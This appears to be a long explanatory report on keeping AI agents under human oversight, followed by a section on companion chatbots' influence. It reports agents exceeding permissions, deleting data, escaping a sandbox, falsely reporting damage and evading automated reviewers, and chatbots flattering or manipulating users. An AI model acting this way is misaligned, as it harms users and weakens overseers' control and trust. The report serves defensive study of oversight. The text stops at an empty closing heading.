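Agents sometimes use permissions that a task doesn't need. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked four coding agents to tidy up a project, and three deleted a file of old settings that the user hadn't told them to remove. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 19.5 per cent of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. Its scenarios were meant to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

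An instruction to an agent is a weaker protection than a permission. In Claude Code, written instructions influence what the model attempts but, according to Anthropic's documentation, don't change what the program allows. Many instructions also have no equivalent permission. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code. By a classifier's estimate, 16.6 per cent had a matching built-in control, and human annotators' labels suggest the true share is well below that. "Never commit secrets", for example, has no matching permission because it depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

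*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a software gate that enforced the limits. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a limit in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, agents tried to cross a limit in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. In one of those steps, the agent tried to purge a calendar system with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times. A separate account for the invoice agent would be of little use if the agent could read a folder containing the finance director's bank password.

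Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access and nothing narrows it again. They trace the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live database in July 2025 to a configuration that let it write to live systems during development work. The furniture maker could set every extra permission to expire after a month unless someone renews it.

### A closed workspace

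An isolated workspace, or sandbox, restricts which files and outside services an agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default in the company's coding agent, Codex, and on a user's own computer the operating system typically confines the agent to the current project. The sandbox's restrictions apply even if the model ignores its instructions.

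Isolation is inconvenient because real work needs resources from outside the sandbox. In the 290 reports, sandboxes blocked tests and stopped programs from building. Some products then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users switch the sandbox off. Even a working sandbox doesn't protect anything inside it, including any passwords the user has shared with the agent. Isolation can also fail outright. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a cyber-security evaluation.

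The invoice agent's workspace doesn't block the £4,180 payment because the agent has to reach the bank to do its job. If the fraudster's email had told the agent to upload the supplier list to his website, the workspace would have blocked the upload because it gives the agent no connection to that site.

### A ceiling on losses

A spending limit works without anybody judging whether a payment is right. The company can calculate the most it could lose:

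**greatest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices**

If an agent can pay invoices of up to £5,000 a day in total and a clerk checks the company's bank statement every fifth working day, the company could lose £25,000 between checks. Daily checks would reduce the possible loss to £5,000. Cutting the limit to £1,000 a day would do the same, but daily checks wouldn't hold up genuine invoices. The bank should enforce the limit, because an agent might fail to apply a limit in its instructions, or apply it wrongly.

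A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given period, whatever their value. It can help stop an agent stuck in a loop from sending the same small payment two hundred times. The company could also allow only one new supplier account a day.

The £4,180 payment to the fraudster is under the daily limit, and his account is the first new one that day. A second invoice of the same size would have to wait.

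### How an automated reviewer works

The next layer, a reviewer, is the only one that checks whether an action fits what the person asked for. Anthropic's documentation describes one such reviewer, Claude Code's auto mode. The user's fixed rules apply first and normally block any banned action. The agent can then read files and edit most files in its project without review. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the reviewer.

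The reviewer receives the user's messages, her standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, withholding the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholding the contents prevents hostile text on a web page from influencing the reviewer.

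The version in that article works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

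By default, the reviewer blocks a long list of actions, such as destroying files that existed before the session, changing live systems and weakening security checks. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, a user who wants the agent to overwrite the project's history also has to say which branch. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

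Companies can add their own rules, but a developer's exception can override some of the company's blocks. Anthropic therefore advises putting absolute bans in centrally managed settings, where they take effect before the reviewer sees the action.

After repeated blocks, the reviewer hands decisions back to the user, who can't change how many blocks trigger this. If the agent is running unattended and there is nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the program refuses the action. The reviewer also enforces limits that a user mentions in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked". But it finds them by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost when the program shortens a long session.

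OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, examines only the actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox unobserved.

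The reviewer in the coding tool Cursor can open files before it allows or blocks an action, because a command that runs a script may be harmless or dangerous depending on the script. This gives it information that Anthropic's reviewer may lack, but probably also exposes it to text planted by an attacker. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe running the same test case repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

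Suppose the furniture maker has a reviewer like Anthropic's. That morning, the clerk wrote "Pay Harlow's invoice today". The reviewer receives her message and the payment command but not the fraudster's email, so it can't tell where the account number came from. It should block the payment because she never mentioned a new account, but it treats her message as consent and lets the payment through.

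### Stopping the agent

At ten past four, the bank texts the clerk that the company has a new payee, and she presses "stop". The button should cut off the agent's access to the bank and the accounting system. If it only sends a message, stopping depends on the agent reading and obeying that message. Without access, the agent can't pay anyone else, but the £4,180 payment is already in the bank's queue.

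A stop command is useful only if somebody notices the problem, and agents are poor at reporting their own mistakes. In the file-damage reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in 11 per cent. The warning should therefore come from a separate system, as the bank's text did.

A common way to keep a restarted agent from paying twice is to give each payment a unique reference, so the bank recognises a repeated request and ignores it. This fails if the agent makes up a new reference when it retries. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) looked for this kind of error in 288 runs of Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5.5 and found no changed references and no duplicate effects. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model on tasks that researchers wrote. Because no such errors occurred,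 the runs also couldn't show whether the study's own safeguard would have prevented a duplicate.

### Undoing the damage

The clerk has three ways to prevent or repair the effects of the agent's actions. She can restore earlier records from a snapshot, which is a saved copy. Delayed execution gives her time to cancel an action before it takes effect. If she can no longer cancel an action, she can try to offset it with a compensating action, such as asking the fraudster's bank to return the money.

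YoloFS, a file system built by the researchers who studied the 290 reports, combines the first two. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it takes a snapshot after each command. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS, and users had to step in less.

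Only the user can accept or discard an agent's changes in YoloFS. Ordinary version control, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their work, stores its history in a folder that an agent can delete. A company should also keep its backups where its agent can't reach them. With YoloFS, a person still has to review the changes at the end, so fatigue remains a risk.

Among the reports that recorded whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent described at least some data that nobody could recover, 29 per cent described damage that needed substantial work to repair, and 31 per cent described easily repaired damage. Restoring files from a snapshot can't undo a password leak, because whoever read the password still knows it.

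The clerk restores Harlow Timber's old account number from a snapshot, which protects next month's payment but doesn't bring back this month's. The company keeps the £4,180 only because she cancels the payment during the bank's overnight hold. If the bank had paid immediately, the company would have had to ask for the money back and would still have owed Harlow £4,180.

### Whether this is still human control

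People set the agent's permissions, spending limit and overnight delay, and a person cancelled the payment, but a model had approved it. Whether people control such a system is disputed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action. The study drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. New users of Claude Code let it run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops or the user interrupts it.

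Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but they may also have taken on harder tasks that need more correction. Not every interruption catches a mistake. About 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

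The study also sampled 998,481 actions by agents on Anthropic's public interface, and 0.8 per cent of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can undo much of what an agent does, so the share would be much higher for an agent that pays invoices. Claude itself classified each action's risk and reversibility and whether a person was involved. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, and they found that Claude often overestimated human involvement.

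Wang and colleagues dispute that a model can take over the judgment. They argue that an attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model that checks it. They also object that users can't observe an automatic check of their intentions, so they can't learn how far to trust it. Willison wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. He doubts that any reviewer could catch, for example, a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary steps for running a test.

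The critics are right that users mostly can't see the errors that matter. Claude Code lists the actions its reviewer recently blocked, so a user can spot a wrong block, but a wrong approval looks like any other action. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although Anthropic's study called such questions an important kind of oversight.

But people can find a reviewer's errors by testing it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic hired, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic changed the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This kind of testing can support what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because it lets someone at the company learn what the system gets wrong. A company that never tests its reviewer still controls the outer limits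 but has little control over what happens inside them. The furniture maker could send its agent a false change of bank details once a month, using one of its own accounts, and see which layer stops the payment.

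## Choosing, equipping and testing the people who oversee

The furniture maker kept its £4,180 because a clerk was at her desk at ten past four, read the bank's text and knew which payment to cancel. If she had been on holiday, the money would probably have been lost. A company can plan human oversight instead of relying on luck by using the framework that Gaube and colleagues wrote after a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

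### Who watches what

The framework separates the *task layer*, where the AI system does its job with or without people's help, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that job and intervene to reduce its risks. The clerk works in the oversight layer when she checks the invoice agent's payments and in the task layer when she types up delivery notes for it. The company has to allow time for both roles, or she will neglect the one without a daily deadline.

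Oversight usually needs several people, because some problems are visible only from a distance. *Real-time oversight* means correcting or stopping single actions before they do harm. *Systemic oversight* means studying many actions together and changing the system, or the way people use it, to prevent future harm. *Compliance oversight* means checking the work against laws and contracts and enforcing them. For the invoice agent, the roles might look like this:

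| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Accounts clerk, with a named deputy | Finance director, helped by the vendor's engineer | Outside accountant who reports to the owner |
| Authority | Refuse or hold any payment; cut off the agent's access | Change its rules, limits and tools; withdraw it | See any record; suspend the agent until the owner decides |
| Information | Invoice, order, delivery note, changes to the supplier's account | Totals by supplier, cash forecast, the clerk's refusals | Contracts, logs, suppliers' complaints, changes to the rules |
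| Time | Three and a half hours a week, plus cover during the bank's overnight hold | An hour every Friday, and half a day after any change to the agent | A day every three months |

The clerk's hours are based on forty invoices a week at five minutes each, the time assumed in the break-even calculation. The other times are guesses, which the company should correct after a month or two. The accountant is from outside the company because a finance director could have the agent pay her own sham invoices and would not report herself.

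Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The clerk and her deputy could do the same, so the rota should say which of them is responsible each day. This suggests the template exposes gaps in a plan, but not that organisations that use it suffer less harm.

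### Handover, error detection and synergy

The framework gives oversight three possible aims. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the agent fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the agent stops halfway through an order because it can't read an invoice, a clerk overseeing payments has to know what it has already paid. *Error detection* is harder because the agent may give no sign of trouble, so the clerk must notice a wrong account number herself. *Synergy*, in which she and the agent do better together than either would alone, is harder still because she has to stop the wrong payments and leave the right ones alone. If she holds every tenth payment, she may catch some errors, but she will also delay payments to good suppliers.

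Whatever the aim, Gaube and colleagues ask five things about an overseer: whether she has the right information, can spot signs of trouble, interprets them correctly, can act, and has an effective intervention available. In the case of the £4,180 payment, the bank gave the clerk both the information and the chance to intervene.

More information doesn't always help an overseer notice signs of trouble. In one user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants missed small but important errors on a wordy screen that listed the agent's steps. A stop button doesn't help overseers notice trouble either, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

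### Why capable people miss errors

One reason is automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may overlook signs of an error or believe that the system's judgment is better than their own. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on older research to describe two forms of the bias. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

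People also struggle to stay vigilant when they watch passively for long periods, and approval fatigue makes this worse when every item needs an answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user of generative AI told interviewers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Another interviewee's coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote all the code. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer know what a normal invoice looks like.

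Finally, an organisation can pressure its overseers to agree with the AI. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A purchasing manager who complains whenever a payment is late has a similar effect, even without a target.

### Two recent experiments

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each write six small programs with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass didn't prove that the code was right.

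Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an overseer's stated confidence is a poor check on her work.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they probably spent some of the extra time making the repair.

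Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had turned out. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. Seeing the agent fail may also briefly make people more attentive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so the evidence is weak.

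The other experiment used a more clerical task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check carbon dioxide emissions figures against tables in company reports. The participants believed an AI system had suggested the figures. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether anyone who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good work earned a bonus.

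People accepted more wrong figures when flagging an error meant extra work. Bonuses had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey about a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. But the researchers couldn't assign scepticism at random, so making trusting people more sceptical might not improve their performance.

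Both experiments took place outside people's real jobs. Results from one group also may not fit another, so the company will have to test its own clerk. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy switched to incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the general public.

The evidence so far favours a clerk who has processed invoices by hand and has some doubts about the agent over one who is mainly an enthusiast for AI. Refusing a payment should take her no more effort than approving it. If a refusal means a form, a phone call and an argument with the purchasing manager, the company gives her an incentive to agree. It could instead let her refuse with one click and have a colleague handle the follow-up.

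To keep her skills, she could also process ten invoices a week herself before seeing what the agent did with them. Neither experiment tested this, but it would at least give the company an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

### When oversight makes things worse

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that such policies can do harm.

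The first problem is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Police in London judged that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

The second step is that the promise of a human check makes flawed systems acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk. It still let judges use the score in sentencing if they exercised their own discretion. Green argues that discretion doesn't repair a bad score, and that if the court wouldn't allow the tool without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

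The official who confirmed the output then becomes the scapegoat for the managers who chose the system and the vendor who designed it. In a 2019 paper, M. C. Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone". The human operator takes the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. If the £4,180 had gone missing while the clerk was releasing four hundred payments in a morning, the company might well have reported that she "failed to verify the account".

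Green's first step is slightly too strong. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in one task, though only 8 per cent in another. People evidently catch some errors under some conditions, so it is worth finding out which conditions help.

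Green proposes that a government agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight is effective. The agency couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its case.

That would remove much of the false security, but evidence goes out of date. A clerk who catches most errors in March may catch fewer in September, after six quiet months, and the vendor may have changed the model by then. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that most deployers can't afford thorough tests of multi-step behaviour. A test before launch can therefore cover only part of what an overseer will face.

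The reply also leaves the problem of blame mostly unsolved. Green argues that even reliable oversight would let managers and vendors escape responsibility for their own choices. If the clerk catches 80 per cent of errors, someone other than the clerk decided that missing one in five was acceptable.

So the company needs proof before deployment and has to repeat the test afterward. If the result is bad, it has to restrict the agent, for example by lowering its payment limit or removing its access to the bank. A private company also has no public review of the kind Green wants, and the outside accountant is a weak substitute because the owner pays her.

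### Who has to answer

Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility can keep a clerk out of the crumple zone. A person is *answerable* for harm if others may rightly ask her to explain and justify what happened. Under their version, *strict moral answerability*, she can be answerable even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Some legal offences similarly require no intention or negligence. The finance director wrote the agent's rules, set its limits and decided how much time the clerk would have, so she would have to answer for a fraudulent payment. The clerk would have to answer for much less, such as ignoring the bank's text.

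The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for harm she couldn't have foreseen, because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had that opportunity earlier, when she could have guarded against harm of that type. The director couldn't have predicted this email, but she knew that fraudsters change account numbers. The reply is weaker for a new kind of harm. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms that a person's role requires her to guard against, and people may disagree about what a role requires.

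The director can be answerable for what happened without being to blame for it. She can *justify* it by showing that the rules and the agent's conduct were right, or *excuse* it by admitting a gap in the rules that she couldn't reasonably have known about. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The people who may demand an answer are those whose interests the rules should have protected, such as a self-employed upholsterer whose £300 the agent wrongly withheld. The upholsterer is still owed an explanation even if the company's logs are too poor to provide one.

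Legal liability is a separate question. The furniture maker may owe the upholsterer interest under her contract even though nobody behaved badly. The director may also owe her an explanation, though no court would order one.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and say it would need further work to cover an institution or several people who share oversight. The furniture maker is a company with three overseers, so treating the finance director as the answerable person goes beyond the account they defend.

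An honest answer also depends on records. On Baum and colleagues' account, the principal answers from the agent's written rules, the trail of its actions and the record of her inspections. For a single payment, the company should be able to produce:

- the rules and limits in force that day, who last changed them and why
- the version of the model and the permissions it had
- the invoice, emails and account details that the agent used
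- what the automated reviewer received and decided
- what the clerk's screen showed, what she decided, and how many other payments she handled that day
- the last inspection that covered payments of this kind, and what changed afterwards.

The clerk's workload belongs in the file because it shows whether she had a fair chance of catching the error. The agent's explanation can be included too, but it proves little. Zhu and Cai call an outcome verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own narrative can confirm it. The file also has to be short enough for a person to read.

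### Planting errors

The most direct way to find out whether an overseer catches errors is to plant some and count. For the invoice agent, the test could work like this:

1. The outside accountant writes the false invoices and keeps the only list of them. She includes several kinds, such as a changed account number, a duplicate, a price above the order and a bill for goods that never arrived.
2. She sends them through the automated reviewer and uses only those it allows, because these are the errors that the clerk will meet.
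3. She mixes them into the clerk's ordinary work. The clerk knows that tests happen but not when.
4. All the payments go to accounts that the company owns, and the accountant cancels any that the clerk misses.
5. She records which planted errors the clerk stopped, and which genuine payments.

Suppose the clerk catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80 per cent. With so few errors, chance could have raised or lowered her score. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true catch rates that are compatible with the result. If p is the share she caught, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the two ends of the range are:

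**[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

The interval here is (0.864 ± 0.157) ÷ 1.128, or about 63 to 90 per cent. If the director had decided beforehand that she needed at least 70 per cent, this result wouldn't show that the clerk meets that standard. A larger test would narrow the interval. If the clerk caught 96 of 120, the rate would still be 80 per cent, but the interval would run from 72 to 86 per cent.

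The director can put these rates into her break-even formula. With the same review cost and error rate, a review pays for itself on payments above about £635 if the clerk catches 63 per cent of errors, and above about £444 if the clerk catches 90 per cent. The director had assumed 60 per cent, which gave a limit of £667, so the result gives her no reason to raise the limit.

If the clerk sees forty invoices a week and 0.5 per cent are wrong, she meets a real error about once every five weeks. Planting thirty errors at one a week would take seven months and make errors six times as common, which might keep her more alert than usual. The company could instead give her sixty copied invoices in one day, half of them wrong. That would be much quicker, but she would know it was a test, and the company would learn little about her attention during ordinary work.

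### What the score leaves out

The company also has to count false alarms. Suppose the clerk catches 80 per cent of wrong payments but also stops 5 per cent of genuine ones. If 5 out of 1,000 payments were wrong, she would stop 4 of those and about 50 genuine ones. Only about 7 per cent of her refusals would be right, and with some 50 suppliers waiting for their money, her colleagues would soon press her to stop refusing payments.

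The score also depends on which errors the accountant chose. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the easiest task would have given a far higher rate than the hardest. The company should therefore look at each kind of error separately, although with only seven or eight errors of each kind, it will learn only which kinds the clerk plainly misses.

Errors that nobody thought to plant are the hardest to deal with. The purchasing manager's brother sends invoices that are each in order, so a test made up of single false invoices would not cover his kind of fraud. The accountant could test the finance director's systemic oversight by inventing a supplier that bills £600 a fortnight and seeing whether anyone asks what it does.

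The accountant can look for errors she hasn't imagined by rechecking a random sample of released payments from scratch, ringing suppliers and looking in the warehouse. Even if she checked 200 and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

Planted errors also don't test whether the clerk can take over from the agent. To test that, the director could switch the agent off one morning without warning and see whether the clerk can find out which payments it has already made and make the rest by hand.

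## How emotionally engaging systems affect a user's choices

Researchers study companion chatbots by changing how they behave and checking whether people's choices change. These experiments give good evidence that a chatbot can keep someone talking for another minute after they say goodbye, and that a warmer chatbot makes people somewhat more attached to it within a month. The evidence that companion chatbots leave people unable to stop using them is much weaker.

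### Influence, manipulation and dependence

Suppose the companion that remembers its user's job interview suggests that she practise her answers, and she does, though she would otherwise have watched television. The app has influenced her, and she may well be glad of it. To show influence, researchers have to know what users would have done without the suggestion, so they usually send it to a randomly chosen half of users and compare the two groups.

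A difference in behaviour doesn't by itself show manipulation, which works through a false belief or a weakness that the user has good reason to reject. The researcher also has to find out why people's behaviour changed, and whether they would still approve of the change if they knew how the company had caused it.

Dependence takes longer to show. The best evidence would be users who tried to cut down and failed, and who saw less of their friends as their use grew. Being fond of a companion or spending a long evening with it isn't dependence. Manipulation can work on someone who has used a chatbot for only fifteen minutes, before any dependence has formed, and a lonely person can come to depend on a companion that has never manipulated them.

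### Human-like cues

People tend to treat machines socially without deciding to. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to research from the 1980s and 1990s, which found that people followed politeness norms with computers. An AI companion gives people far more to respond to, such as a name, a face, jokes and a life story.

A user can know that an AI companion's story is false and still be affected by it. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. One woman felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a restaurant nearby and, when she asked how it knew, said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew this was invented but still felt less lonely.

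The best experimental evidence on human-like cues comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that goes with "relationship-seeking" behaviour, including humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. They added or subtracted that pattern to make five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

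The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The last two rows use standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. The other rows use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
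| Relying on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

Because people were randomly assigned to versions, the results are solid evidence of influence. Attachment and appeal peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat below that peak.

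It is harder to say whether the influence was manipulative. Claiming to have had a childhood is deceptive, unlike telling a joke, but the experiment increased both behaviors together, so it can't show how much of the attachment came from the false claims.

### Memory and constant availability

Chen and Hiniker's participants often mentioned their AI companions' memory. One said that when her companion brought up a small detail from days earlier, she felt it cared about her. Another grew more affectionate as the app learned about her, until it was "more than a tool" to her.

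Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving a randomly chosen half of participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the model without access. But memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable participants found the model, or on their health, and it moved them only about 3 points towards seeing it as a friend. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm version thought it was more personalised than those with a cold one did, so some of the feeling of being remembered may come from tone.

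The interviews and the trial don't necessarily conflict. A month of ten-minute chats leaves little to remember, and participants knew when the study would end. Memory may matter more after two years, when a user would lose a long shared history by leaving.

An AI companion's constant availability removes the user's reason to look elsewhere. If a friend is asleep at three in the morning, the user has to wait, call someone else or cope alone. A companion answers at once, and Hwang and colleagues note that users needn't worry about annoying it. That can be a relief, but the user may get out of the habit of asking anyone else.

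A single reply can encourage a user both to seek other people and to stay with the AI companion. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study was afraid of still being single at college. Her companion told her that she would meet "so many cool people" and added, "you have me". She said this reply changed how she saw the situation. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gave all participants similar access, so it can't measure the effect of round-the-clock availability.

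### Flattery

A companion that always agrees with its user can affect how the user treats other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues studied people who talked to an AI about a personal conflict. Those whose AI flattered and agreed with them were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those whose AI didn't. The flattered group also trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

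An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or ask the user to consider that person's view. If a woman has quarrelled with her sister, such a companion may leave her more certain that she is right and less inclined to call. She might then have one fewer person to talk to and trust the companion more. The study shows the first step of this process. Saying one would use an AI again is far from depending on it, so "dependence" in the paper's title overstates what the study measured.

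*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examines ordinary use through 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A single transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

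About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already believed. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

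Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm, with signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

Both the potential for disempowerment and the signs of it were more common when users seemed strongly attached to the AI. This doesn't show that attachment caused the problem, since a person in a crisis may become both more attached and easier to mislead. The measurements are also fairly rough. Claude rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and over 95 per cent of its ratings in a validation test were within one level of a human's, but on a scale that short, being off by one level can be a serious error.

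In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. A company that trains its model to win approval could therefore unintentionally make it more flattering.

### Expressed needs

Companions also produce messages that express needs. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said good morning and told her companion she loved him, the companion would repeatedly ask whether she meant it. Another participant complained that he was tired of studying. His companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he dropped his complaint to ask what was worrying it.

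This works because a user who came for comfort ends up giving it, and people find it harder to leave someone they feel responsible for. If the companion has no feelings to hurt, this sense of responsibility rests on a false belief. Warmth may strengthen that belief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a warm version for a month raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, though most still thought it wasn't.

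A chatbot can also pursue a goal that its user doesn't know about. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion named Day and gave it undisclosed aims for its conversations. Over a month, 22 adults chatted with it for a total of about 75 hours. Some felt "pushed" when Day kept asking about their feelings. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, people felt that it was taking over.

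The researchers then revealed Day's strategies. Some participants felt more in control once they knew them, while others were disenchanted. Revealing the strategies comes close to a direct test for manipulation, because people judge the influence after they understand it. The divided reactions also show why no company can decide for all its users at once whether an influence is manipulative.

### Appeals when a user says goodbye

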